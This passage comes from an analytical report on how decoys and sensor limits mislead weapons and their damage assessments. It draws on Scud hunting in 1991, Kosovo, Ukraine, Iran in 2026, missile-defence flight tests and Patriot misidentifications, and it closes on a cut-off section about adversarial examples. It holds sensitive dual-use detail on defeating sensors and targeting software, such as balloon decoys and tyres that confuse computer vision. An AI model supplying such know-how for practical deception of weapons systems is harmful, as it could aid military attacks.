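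The claimed total of 80 launchers destroyed was impossible in any case. The Survey thought Iraq had at most thirty-odd mobile launchers when the war began, and 19 are known to have survived. If Iraq started with 35 and aircraft destroyed all 16 that went missing, at least 64 of the 80 claims were wrong or counted the same launcher twice.

Iraq had scattered decoys around the launch areas. United Nations observers who later oversaw their destruction reported that, even on the ground, the best were impossible to tell from real launchers by eye beyond 25 yards. Aircrews also mistook ordinary vehicles for launchers, because a tanker lorry looked much like a launcher on radar or infrared sensors. On 30 January, US commanders showed reporters film from an F-15E strike aircraft and said it showed at least three mobile launchers, and possibly seven. The Survey concluded that the vehicles were far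 more likely to have been commercial fuel trucks. If civilians were driving them, the commanders were presenting false engagements as successes. The Survey does not divide the 80 claims between decoys and lorries, so nobody can calculate separate rates of wasted and false engagements.

A small trial before the war, with a known target, gave a more accurate picture than 80 combat reports. In late 1990, in a project called Touted Gleem, US crews flew several types of strike aircraft at night against a real Scud launcher. They had its exact coordinates, but it was still "virtually impossible to find", especially when its missile was lowered. Crews had similar trouble during the war, when over 80 per cent of the launches were at night. Patrolling crews saw 42 launches but could make out the target well enough to drop weapons in only eight cases, according to the Survey's summary report, quoted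 in PBS Frontline's *ss-1 scud*. A launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* points out that this could leave an aircraft with 78 square miles to search.

Iraq's launches fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to an average of 1.5 a day afterwards, which gave commanders another reason to believe the claims. The Survey thought the patrols probably did disrupt the launch crews. But launches partly recovered in the fifth week, and Iraq fired about as many in the last eight days of the war as in the second week. The lull could not show whether launchers had been destroyed or were hiding, since either would stop them firing. Analysts did not get a full picture of the decoy programme until some months after the war.

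### Kosovo and the disputed tank count

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbian forces in Kosovo for 78 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) sets out the rival counts of what the aircraft hit.

| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's tentative estimate, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO's assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
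| Serbian claims | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Newsweek, from a leaked NATO draft, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The counts differ so much partly because they measure different things. NATO counted vehicles that its aircraft had successfully struck. Newsweek's figures came from a team that searched Kosovo in July for remaining equipment, at some sites three months after the attack. The team found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. By then the Serbs had taken away whatever they could repair or use for parts, so 14 is a minimum. The magazine that pointed this out was defending the Air Force, but the point is fair. The Serbian count is also doubtful, because the general who gave the figure of 13 tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft.

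NATO's figure of 93 is harder to check. The Independent reported how NATO sorted 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators confirmed 26 on site and accepted 67 from "multiple sources", which together make the 93. Another 19 were duplicates, 60 were impossible to confirm, and 9 had hit decoys. Known decoy hits were 6 per cent of the 162 strikes left after removing duplicates. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 43 per cent, and if the 67 did too, it would be 84 per cent. The last figure is very unlikely, but inspection of the wrecks could not rule it out.

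The figure of 67 depended on how independent the sources were. NATO required at least one source besides the pilot, such as film from a U-2 spy plane or video from a drone, and 45 per cent of the confirmed strikes had two or more. But a dummy that could fool a pilot at 10,000 feet might also look real in images taken from 70,000. The sources would then agree because they shared the same error, as when the two classifiers make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

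The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* reported that 250 undamaged tanks left Kosovo in the Serbian withdrawal. In the last days of the war, American commanders had said that NATO had destroyed half of the 300 tanks there. If both totals are about right, NATO destroyed no more than 50. This rules out the commanders' claim and fits the 26 wrecks. NATO's figure of 93 could still be right, but only if the Serbs quickly repaired many of the damaged tanks or observers failed to notice the damage.

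The decoys were often crude. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) describes a fake bridge made of plastic sheeting and fake weapons made of logs on lorry wheels. But a strike on a decoy does not always mean that it fooled the pilot. Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft in Kosovo, writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that pilots often didn't try to tell decoys from tanks. They had plenty of bombs and few targets, so they attacked whatever they found, and if it vanished when hit, it had probably been a decoy. This policy is reasonable if the only harm is wasted bombs, but it makes the number of decoys hit weak evidence of how well pilots could have distinguished them if they had tried.

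In 2010, Haun returned to six places he had attacked. Where he had seen the target clearly, witnesses confirmed his reports, including one of a self-propelled gun that he hit with a missile. The exception was a strike on a long metal barn. Intelligence had placed Serbian tanks in the village, fresh earth banks stood nearby, and heavy tracks led from the banks to the barn. Drone footage had shown the Serbs hiding vehicles in a similar building the day before.

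All these clues were correct, but the tanks had left the day before the attack. The owners then moved their tractor, car and 60 sheep into the barn, and were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit. They escaped into the woods. Haun had believed for over a decade that the attack had succeeded.

### Ukraine

In August 2022 the Press Herald carried a Washington Post story about Ukraine's wooden decoys of HIMARS, the American rocket launchers it had begun to use that summer. The Post reported that the decoys could be indistinguishable from real artillery through the cameras of Russian drones. The drones sent the decoys' locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired cruise missiles at the decoys. A senior Ukrainian official said that the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks and that Ukraine was building more.

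The figure of ten came from the side that gained from the story, and nobody published a list of impacts. An American diplomat quoted by Promote Ukraine gave it some support, saying that the Russians had "claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent". Claimed hits outnumbered launchers, as they had with the Scuds. The diplomat had his own side to defend, but the United States knew how many launchers it had supplied.

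To protect its bombers at Engels air base, Russia painted outlines of bombers on the concrete and laid car tyres across the wings of real ones, as satellite images showed in 2023. A painted outline has the right shape from above but no height and no engine heat, so it might work against a quick look at a satellite image and little else. The tyres were probably meant for missiles that compare the view from their camera with a stored picture. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on a plane make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise. No published trial seems to show how well the tyres work.

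Camouflage did not stop Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025, when pilots used video to steer small drones into bombers at several Russian bases. Some of the aircraft in the footage had tyres on their wings. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. Ukraine's count was about twice the American estimate, even though bombers on open concrete are among the easiest targets in war to count from space.

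Both sides also use small drones with automatic target lock. A pilot picks the target, and software keeps the drone pointed at it after jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, of the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This gain is evidence only about steering, because the pilot has already decided what the object is and a hit on a wooden decoy launcher counts as a success.

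The speed of adaptation is easier to document for jamming than for decoys. Daniel Patt, of the Hudson Institute think tank, told the US Congress that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its target 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming, the figure was 6 per cent. Patt estimated that a new weapon stays at its most effective for about two weeks. Decoys may take longer to develop than a new jamming signal, although the wooden launchers appeared within about two months of the real ones. Haun found that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days in Kosovo.

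These periods are short compared with a weapons test. The sample reliability claim for the drone over farmland covers April to September, which is more than four times as long as Excalibur took to lose nearly all its accuracy.

### Iran in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in early 2026 repeated the Scud problem on a larger scale. The Algemeiner's *Iran Retains Significant Missile Capability Despite Weeks of US-Led Strikes* reported that many of the sites struck in the first five weeks were believed to have held dummy installations. The decoys left the United States uncertain how many launchers it had destroyed, according to intelligence reports that the New York Times cited in April (summarised in *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck*). Ynetnews' *US intelligence* relays an estimate from CNN's sources that about half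 of the launchers remained, possibly including some buried under rubble.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead cited the rate of fire, saying on 19 March that Iranian missile attacks were "down 90 percent since the start of the conflict", according to *Iranian Missile Bunkers Are Being Repaired Within Hours After Attack*. The intelligence suggested that Iran might be keeping many launchers in caves and bunkers. The drop in fire mattered to the people under attack, but, like the lull of 1991, it could not show how many launchers had been destroyed.

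Impossible claims are also harder to expose in Iran, because outsiders don't know how many missiles it had before the war. The Jerusalem Post gives estimates from 2,500 to about 6,000. If strikes destroyed 1,500 missiles, that would be 60 per cent of the lower estimate but only 25 per cent of the higher one. A hit on a bunker may also leave the missiles inside intact. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* reports that US forces, short of bunker-busting bombs, often tried to seal the entrances and trap the missiles inside, with mixed results.

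Some of the evidence for Iranian decoys was fake. Images circulated online that seemed to show aircraft painted on the ground to attract bombs, but Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found watermarks identifying them as AI-generated. In a real video from the Israeli military, an aircraft struck what some viewers thought was a dummy helicopter, but SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found no official confirmation of this. Anyone who compiles a record of decoy strikes from public footage now has to check that the footage is real and that the object struck was a decoy.

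The attackers used deception as well. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, report wreckage that gives the clearest evidence yet of American air-launched decoys over Iran. Such a decoy imitates an aircraft on radar, and defenders who switch on their equipment to track it reveal where that equipment is. (Decoys that accompany ballistic missiles have a test record of their own.)

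### Why simple decoys work

A decoy only has to match the detail that the sensor can resolve. Suppose each pixel of a drone's camera covers 10 centimetres at a distance of 1 kilometre. A lorry 2.5 metres wide is then 25 pixels across, and a convincing copy needs wheels, mirrors and a plausible cab. At 5 kilometres each pixel covers half a metre and the lorry is 5 pixels across, so a box of the right proportions may be enough.

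The enemy can influence that distance. Serbian guns and missiles kept Haun above 10,000 feet, and when he flew lower he had to manoeuvre so much that he had no time to search. The air defences made the decoys more effective without shooting anything down. If a threat model includes decoys but leaves out air defences, testers could fly closer and search for longer than would be possible in war.

Weather can have a similar effect. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the 1991 air campaign and found that sensors meant to identify targets in bad weather worked less well than the Pentagon had reported, or not at all, at higher altitudes or through cloud, smoke, dust or high humidity.

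Adding a second kind of sensor makes a decoy more expensive, because it must then have the right heat or radar echo as well as the right shape. The $5,000 decoy in the earlier example stopped being worthwhile once the discriminator recognised 99 per cent of them. If the second sensor raised the price to $50,000, that threshold would fall to 90 per cent, and the enemy would still have a reason to build decoys if the discriminator recognised fewer than that. But the tanker lorries of 1991 resembled launchers on both infrared and radar at no cost to Iraq.

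Several of the successful deceptions took advantage of something true. The Starfish fires followed a real raid. A Yugoslav official told The Independent that troops in Kosovo fired their missiles and then replaced the real batteries with mock-ups, so that NATO traced the launch to a genuine firing position and found a dummy there. Real tank tracks led to Haun's barn. A general-purpose model that used the surroundings to identify targets would probably have attacked the barn too, unless it had information about how old each clue was and how quickly the tanks could leave.

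Sometimes the false target is a real weapon. Iraq never used its fixed Scud launch sites in the war, but they drew bombs on the first night, when the mobile launchers were already in hiding. Before the 2026 war, American warplanes parked in southern Israel to hold Iran's attention while Israeli jets prepared at a base in the north, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2026). Even with a classifier that labelled all of these objects correctly, its owner would still have been misled about where the threat was.

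### When the decoy also fools the damage assessment

After a strike, analysts try to work out what it hit, usually from aircraft video, drone footage or satellite images. A decoy that fooled the weapon has a good chance of fooling them too, because they view the same object with similar sensors. The decoy may be even harder to recognise once the strike has reduced it to burnt wreckage.

Suppose a discriminator attacks 100 objects, 60 real launchers and 40 decoys, and every attack hits. If analysts recognise only 4 of the decoys, they will record 96 launchers destroyed, when the true number is 60. After 1,000 attacks in the same proportions, they would still estimate the share of real targets at 96 per cent, with a much narrower confidence interval around the wrong figure. They could correct it only by using a source that the decoys do not fool.

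Independent imagery sometimes helps reveal overstated damage claims. According to Just Security, CIA analysts studying satellite images in 1991 found far less damage to Iraqi tanks than the military had claimed, but the dispute was settled only when ground troops found that many of the tanks still worked.

An uncorrected record could also harm a machine discriminator, because developers will want to retrain the software on its own combat data. If 36 of the 96 "launchers" in the new training set are decoys, the software will learn to attack that type of decoy with more confidence, and its score against the same labels will improve.

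A list of strikes also omits the real targets that the weapon never attacked. A log of the 80 claimed kills would not include the 19 surviving Scud launchers. Haun adds that even an accurate kill count is ambiguous. A low count may mean that the aircraft found few targets, or that the enemy hid its tanks and kept them out of the war because it feared air attack. Successful attacks can also make a discriminator's task harder, because if the enemy responds by hiding most of its launchers and putting out more dummies, a larger share of the launcher-like objects in view will be dummies.

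Ground inspections correct some of these errors, but only if they happen quickly. Some of the Kosovo sites were not inspected for three months. Haun writes that the NATO-led force in Kosovo later hauled away wrecks without examining them properly, and he recommends that assessment teams follow the troops into the combat zone. Unexploded bombs kept him away from areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys. In Iraq, inspectors could count surviving launchers because the ceasefire terms gave them access. No comparable public count seems to exist yet for Iran.

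Armies could therefore audit a sample of combat results. For each attack, the weapon would store the sensor data and its classification, and inspectors would visit a random selection of the sites, including some where it had held fire. If, like Haun, they could reach only the sites near main roads, they would have to report that limit, since an enemy might put its decoys elsewhere. The audit's usefulness would also depend on how openly the army reported incidents.

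### Old sensors and human observers

Most of the detailed evidence comes from wars in which people searched for targets with poor sensors. Over Kosovo, Haun looked for tanks with binoculars and paper maps. Five years later, at a similar height over Afghanistan, his targeting pod often let him tell a man from a woman by their walk. Such a pod would have exposed many of the Serbian dummies, and software could examine every frame of its video without fatigue. The 80 false or doubtful Scud claims and the 9 known decoys in Kosovo are therefore not a forecast of a modern discriminator's error rate.

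The limits on what a sensor can register apply to software as well as to people. If a real launcher and a dummy produce the same 5 pixels, no software can separate them from those pixels alone. Better cameras increase the distance at which this happens, but better air defences can force the aircraft to stay further away, and the wooden HIMARS fooled the operators of modern drones. Old information is also as dangerous for a machine as for a pilot. Software could have reached a decision about the barn faster than Haun did, but the extra speed would not have revealed that the tanks had gone.

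The human habits in these records are a weaker guide to how autonomous weapons would perform. Pilots in Kosovo bombed suspected decoys on purpose because bombs were plentiful. Designers of an autonomous weapon would have to build such a policy into its threshold for attacking, and they might choose differently if its missiles were expensive. The policy would also be much more dangerous near civilians. Haun saw Serbian troops take over civilian cars, which NATO's rules protected, and drive them from village to village. A weapon that attacked anything suspicious would have hit some of those troops, along with other people in similar cars.

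Machines may also be vulnerable to tricks that would be useless against people. A pilot would still recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings, but image-matching software might not. Nobody had much reason to try such a trick before armies used this software, so the record of earlier wars doesn't show how many similar tricks might work.

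## What air and missile defence tests proved about telling targets from decoys

Testers know what each target on a test range is because they built it, whereas inspectors can seldom establish what each target was after a war. The longest public attempt to test a discriminator against deliberate deception is the American programme to defend the country against long-range nuclear missiles. Its main system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a homing device that has to pick out the warhead from any decoys and ram it in space.

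### Why light decoys work in space

Air slows a balloon much more than a heavy warhead. Above about 100 kilometres there is almost no air, so a balloon and a warhead released together stay on the same path. The defence therefore has to tell them apart by heat, motion, shape or radar echo. For a missile fired from North Korea at the United States, the flight above that height lasts 20 to 30 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

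Shape does little to help the kill vehicle tell a warhead from a decoy. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that each object looks like a point of light to the infrared sensor until one or two seconds before impact, which is too late to change course much. Until then, the sensor can measure only each point's brightness in a few infrared bands and how that brightness fluctuates. Brightness depends on size, temperature and coating, all of which the attacker controls. A thin balloon warms in sunlight and cools in shade faster than a heavy warhead, but a small heater or different paint can hide the difference. Fluctuations show how an object spins or tumbles, which the attacker can also change.

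Radar cannot easily tell whether a metal-coated balloon contains a warhead, because the coating reflects the signal. An attacker can therefore put the warhead in a balloon and release empty balloons beside it, instead of building decoys that look like a bare warhead. The defence then has to attack every balloon. The American Physical Society says that the US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system would fire four or five interceptors at each object it could not rule out. It has 44 interceptors, so it could cover only 8 to 11 objects, too few for a warhead in one balloon and a dozen convincing empty ones.

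### Flight test IFT-1A

In June 1997 a rocket carried a Boeing infrared sensor past nine objects in space: a mock warhead, three lightweight replicas and five balloons of three sizes. The flight, Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), was meant to test whether the sensor worked in space and to record what the objects looked like, without trying to hit any of them.

Boeing's subcontractor TRW then ran the recorded signals through its discrimination software on the ground. The software extracted a few features from each signal and compared them with predictions of how each object would look at each moment of the flight (the reference data). It ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. In August 1997 the contractors reported that the software had picked out the mock warhead. They called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent".

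TRW was already facing a lawsuit. Nira Schwartz, an engineer it hired in 1995, told the company in February 1996 that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features it needed. TRW fired her the next month, and she sued under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. TRW dropped the addition in October 1996, before the flight. Schwartz later extended her suit to allege that the company had also misrepresented the results of IFT-1A. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supported her allegations and wrote to the White House in 2000, accusing the contractors and the programme office of tampering with the data.

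GAO, Congress's audit office, investigated and published two reports on the same day. *Missile Defense* (2002) examined the test and Postol's allegations, and a companion report with the same main title examined Schwartz's. The reports found that the contractors had disclosed the main limitations in writing, though some only in December 1997 and April 1998. The table lists the choices that affected the reported success.

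| What the contractors did | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| A Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand | The sensor had produced more than 200 times as many false alarms as Boeing's limit allowed, which could have overwhelmed automatic tracking |
| TRW analysed about a third of the collected signals | This left out the early period, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating, and some of the final seconds |
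| TRW cut the reference data to match | The software had to match only the chosen part of the flight |
| TRW changed the model behind the reference data after the flight | The change increased the importance of the mock warhead in the ranking |
| Boeing waived most of its performance requirements before the flight | "Success" and "excellent" had no fixed meaning |

Several of these choices had reasonable explanations. The automatic tracking software was not ready, and the fluctuating temperature interrupted the signals, which would have made TRW's software drop its tracks and start again. Omitting the final seconds is more troubling, because a decoy was rising in the ranking then. The April 1998 report included a few more seconds than the earlier ones, and during those seconds the decoy rose but the warhead stayed first. One explanation for leaving out the rest was that objects had begun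 to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that the omission began several seconds before that. Boeing said the signals were blurred because the sensor was flying past the objects, which would not happen in a real interception.

GAO could not determine whether the missing seconds of data would have led the software to rank a decoy first. TRW officials said that later software had processed a larger set of signals and still chosen the warhead, but GAO found no such analysis in the August report. The claim of success depended on choices the contractors made after seeing the data, and nobody outside had checked it from the raw signals. However, the evidence does not show that the software failed.

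Two groups had reviewed the software before GAO did. Nichols Research, a contractor that advised the programme office, ran it on 48 simulated attacks and found that it met the requirement in 45. But Nichols had given the software the exact features that the warhead and decoys would display, and it used simpler sets of decoys than the one in IFT-1A. Nichols also had the raw flight signals, and it told GAO that testing the software on them would take about two weeks once it had some missing information. It never ran that test, citing limited resources.

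The other group, a team of five scientists from federally funded research centres, did use flight data, and its results matched TRW's. But Boeing and TRW had already processed those data, which covered the same third of the signals. The team called the software well designed but "fragile", because its performance could fall sharply if the reference data were wrong. An enemy who controls how the objects look can deliberately make the reference data wrong.

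The Justice Department relied mainly on these two reviews when it decided in 1999 not to join Schwartz's suit. A critic later complained that GAO had too readily accepted that the contractors had disclosed the main results. GAO replied that it had accepted this only after extensive analysis. That answers the complaint about disclosure, but GAO had also said that it lacked the resources to rerun the software and could not vouch for TRW's claim.

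### Fewer decoys and larger differences

The programme had planned to use the same nine objects in its first interception attempts, but it used only two, the mock warhead and one large balloon. In 1998 an expert panel had advised the programme to show that the kill vehicle could hit a simple target before adding decoys. Raytheon, which built the kill vehicle chosen for the tests, wanted to keep all nine objects and was confident of hitting the right one. Boeing and TRW wanted four, partly because decoys did not always deploy as expected. In IFT-1A one balloon had only partly inflated, and one replica had moved unexpectedly.

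Removing the decoys made engineering sense because hitting a warhead at a closing speed of more than 7 kilometres a second is already hard, but it meant the tests provided little evidence about discrimination. Wright, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the programme, compiled what is publicly known about the decoys. The table covers the seven successful interceptions through 2017 that appear to have included decoys.

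| Test | Other objects near the warhead | Infrared brightness compared with the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| IFT-3 (1999) | One 2.2-metre balloon, rocket stage | Balloon 6 times, stage 3 times |
| IFT-6 and IFT-7 (2001) | One 1.7-metre balloon, rocket stage | Both about 3 times |
| IFT-8 and IFT-9 (2002) | One 1.7-metre and two 0.6-metre balloons, rocket stage | Large balloon and stage about 3 times, small balloons a third to a half |
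| FTG-06b (2014) | Two decoys, rocket stage | Not published |
| FTG-15 (2017) | One decoy, rocket stage | Decoy much dimmer, stage much brighter |

Size alone roughly explains the early figures. The container holding the mock warhead in IFT-3 was about 1.8 metres long and 0.75 metres wide at the base. If it was a simple cone, it covered about 0.68 square metres when seen from the side. A 2.2-metre balloon covers 3.8 square metres, nearly six times as much. A balloon about 0.9 metres across would have been as bright as the warhead if it had the same temperature and coating. None of the balloons in the interceptions from 1999 to 2002 was that size.

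The kill vehicle also had advance information about how bright each object would be. Boese's *Missile Defense Test To Have Three Decoys* reported that the Pentagon intended to make the test more challenging in 2002 by using three balloons instead of one. Wright argues that the extra balloons did not make the choice any harder, because they were much dimmer than the warhead and the kill vehicle already had this information.

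In the 2000 test IFT-5, the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, called this "a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The test could have given the programme its best evidence of how the system handled an unfamiliar decoy, but the kill vehicle never separated from its rocket, so the test produced none.

The American Physical Society counts 11 successes in 20 interception tests since 1999. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, also counts a 2006 test in which the kill vehicle struck the warhead a glancing blow without destroying it, which would bring the total to 12 successes. Even if the 20 tests were comparable, 11 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 32 to 77 per cent.

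The hit rate, however, is almost useless as a measure of discrimination. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists the cause of each failure. Two interceptors never left the ground, three kill vehicles failed to separate, two had guidance faults and one had a sensor that did not cool. No kill vehicle is known to have chosen a decoy when it was supposed to hit the warhead. In the seven tests in the table, the kill vehicle chose correctly every time, which would happen by luck in only about one in 8,000 such series. The tests showed that it could use a large difference in brightness specified beforehand, but not what it would do without one.

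Other test conditions also made interception easier. According to the American Physical Society, the sun brightly lit the target against a dark background in every successful interception. Wright adds that the testers spun the mock warhead in 2017 to keep its signal steady. In an earlier test, they appear to have released the objects almost in a line to keep them all within the sensor's narrow field of view. A real warhead might tumble, and there is no public evidence that GMD has been tested against a tumbling warhead.

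The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) reports that the Missile Defense Agency classified the details of its test targets in May 2002. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a description of every decoy would help an enemy. But outsiders have had less information since then, and for later tests Wright had to estimate the decoys' brightness from video that the agency and its contractor released.

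### The argument over what an enemy could build

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) sets out the main technical case against the system. The eleven scientists and engineers, convened by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, assumed that a country able to build a long-range missile could also build countermeasures of similar sophistication. They described how such a country could hide a warhead among balloons, or surround it with a cooled metal shroud so that the infrared sensor could not detect it in time. They argued from physics and did not fly any of these devices.

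The programme's defenders replied that the study made deception look too easy, partly because it put no upper limit on the attacker's technical skill. Officials told GAO that they were preparing for "nations of concern" that could build only simple targets. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* cites Chevaline, a British project to help missiles get past Soviet defences, which took many years and cost far more than planned. Balloons can also fail to inflate, as the Americans' own did. An attacker who cannot test in space would have to accept that risk, although the American Physical Society notes that balloons meant to enclose a warhead might need only ground tests, which outsiders would not see.

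The agency has also defended its tests as realistic. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reports that the agency's director, Jim Syring, said the 2017 interception had replicated a threat the agency was worried about. He had a good case on speed and distance, because this was the first interception of a target with intercontinental range. His claim is much weaker for decoys, because the objects differed in brightness.

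The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) and GMD's critics are fairly close on what the system has demonstrated. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter in DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, credits GMD with the ability to stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". The American Physical Society agrees that GMD may have some capability against one or a few such missiles. It found that no GMD flight test up to 2021 had included what the Pentagon classes as complex countermeasures. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether North Korea could build something better than simple decoys, which GMD's tests cannot answer.

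Simulation has not filled the gap in testing. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2024 judged the existing models inadequate for operational assessments. A year later, the office said the agency was getting more models independently approved, but enemy missiles were still developing faster than the test targets and models that represent them. DOT&E had also rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because it lacked resources for future flights.

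The evidence is better for Aegis, a ship-based system designed mainly for shorter-range missiles. In February 2024 it tracked a medium-range target, distinguished it from countermeasures and destroyed it. But DOT&E's public account does not describe the countermeasures or how different they looked from the target.

The word "discrimination" can still mean different things in different accounts of the same test. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska observed a target representing an intercontinental missile, and the interception was simulated. Lockheed Martin's *An American Shield* (2025) lists the "detection, tracking, and discrimination of threats in a complex environment" among the test's achievements. DOT&E mentions only that the radar acquired, tracked and reported the target. The radar may well have discriminated between objects, but without a published scoring rule, outsiders cannot tell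 what it got right.

### Patriot in 1991 and 2003

A kill vehicle in space can waste an engagement or miss a warhead, but it is not at risk of mistaking an airliner or friendly aircraft for its target. Patriot, a US Army system that defends smaller areas against missiles and aircraft, operates in shared airspace and has made all three kinds of error.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's modified Scuds often broke up as they fell, and the debris acted as unintended decoys. Patriot had to find a tumbling warhead among the pieces. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. The Army lowered its estimate of Patriot's success rate to 80 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 50 per cent in Israel, and then to 70 and 40 per cent.

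In 1992 GAO concluded that the strongest evidence supported a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of Patriot engagements. The data needed to decide most cases did not exist, so the other 91 per cent cannot be counted as failures. Postol, who later took up the IFT-1A case, studied news video and argued that Patriot had destroyed hardly any warheads. His critics replied that ordinary video was too slow to show what happened. At 30 frames a second, a Scud falling at 2 kilometres a second moves about 67 metres between frames. Full radar recordings from the batteries and prompt examination of the impact sites could have narrowed the dispute considerably.

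Patriot made the opposite error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the software's broad criteria for one. The battery received no valid reply from the Tornado's identification equipment, which had probably failed, and it lacked a link to the wider network that might have corrected the mistake. Its crew had about a minute to decide. Later, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired at it. On 2 April Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

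In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. It also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that operators had been trained to trust software that ran largely automatically. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the batteries faced few missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties in 30 days. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about 1 in 20,000 sorties but 18 per cent of the 11 objects it attacked, counting the nine missiles and two aircraft.

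The task force noted that the identification fault had appeared in many training exercises and that nobody had fixed it. It wanted operators to have more control, though a minute leaves little time for a useful check. To reveal the danger, trials needed many friendly aircraft, some with faulty transponders, and batteries cut off from their headquarters, rather than more hits on target missiles.

### Misidentifications in 2024

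On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. The ship's crew had mistaken the returning jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni force that had been attacking shipping. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed.

Three days later, an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet was badly damaged as it approached Grozny in southern Russia, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to the jet during a Ukrainian drone attack. No enemy had disguised the aircraft in either case. Both crews were expecting small, fast or numerous threats and attacked something else, as the crew of the *Vincennes* had in 1988. The public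 evidence does not show how much the software contributed to either mistake, but it does show that a test should include friendly and civilian aircraft arriving during or soon after an attack, when operators are most ready to fire.

### What a valid test would have needed

IFT-1A was closer to a useful test of discrimination than most later intercept tests, because it had nine objects and did not depend on hitting any of them. A few changes would have made its result much stronger.

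A separate team should have chosen the decoys and kept their appearance from Boeing and TRW. The threat model could have limited that team to materials and methods available to the expected enemy, which would have answered the complaint about attackers of unlimited skill. The team could also have changed the warhead's coating or put the warhead in a balloon. The contractors could still have loaded reference data based on intelligence, but some of it would have been wrong, as it might be in a war. The half-inflated balloon and the oddly moving replica would then have been useful test cases rather than reasons to remove such objects from later flights.

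The testers also needed a scoring rule before launch. For example, the software could pass if, using automatic tracking, it ranked the warhead first at the last moment when a kill vehicle could still change course. A sensor fault that prevented a decision would count as a system failure, but the report would list it separately from a wrong choice. Under such a rule, the decoy's rise in rank near the end would have counted as a failure if the decoy had overtaken the warhead before that moment, and as a warning if it had not.

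All the raw signals should have gone to an independent group before the contractors processed them. Any rule for excluding blurred or noisy data should have been written down in advance, and the contractors should have reported the result with and without the excluded data. The independent group could then have built its own reference data and run the software on data from the whole flight. Nichols estimated that its version of that job would take about two weeks, whereas an interception test now costs $200 million to $300 million.

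One flight would still have been far too little evidence to show a low error rate. More flights with new decoys would have been expensive, but not all of them would have needed an interceptor. DOT&E now recommends "parametric" targets, which have characteristics that testers can vary systematically to explore many possible threats. A discriminator for ground vehicles would be much easier to test this way. A team with plywood, paint and heaters could change the decoys every day, and a drone could record them without firing a weapon.

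## How machine-learning discriminators are fooled, and what defences have been shown to do

A plywood tank can fool both people and software, but software trained on examples can also make mistakes that no person would make. A printed pattern, an odd patch of heat or a change too faint to see may cause one. Researchers call an input designed to cause such a mistake an adversarial example. A test team that built only convincing dummies would miss this kind of deception.

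### Why a change that people ignore can matter

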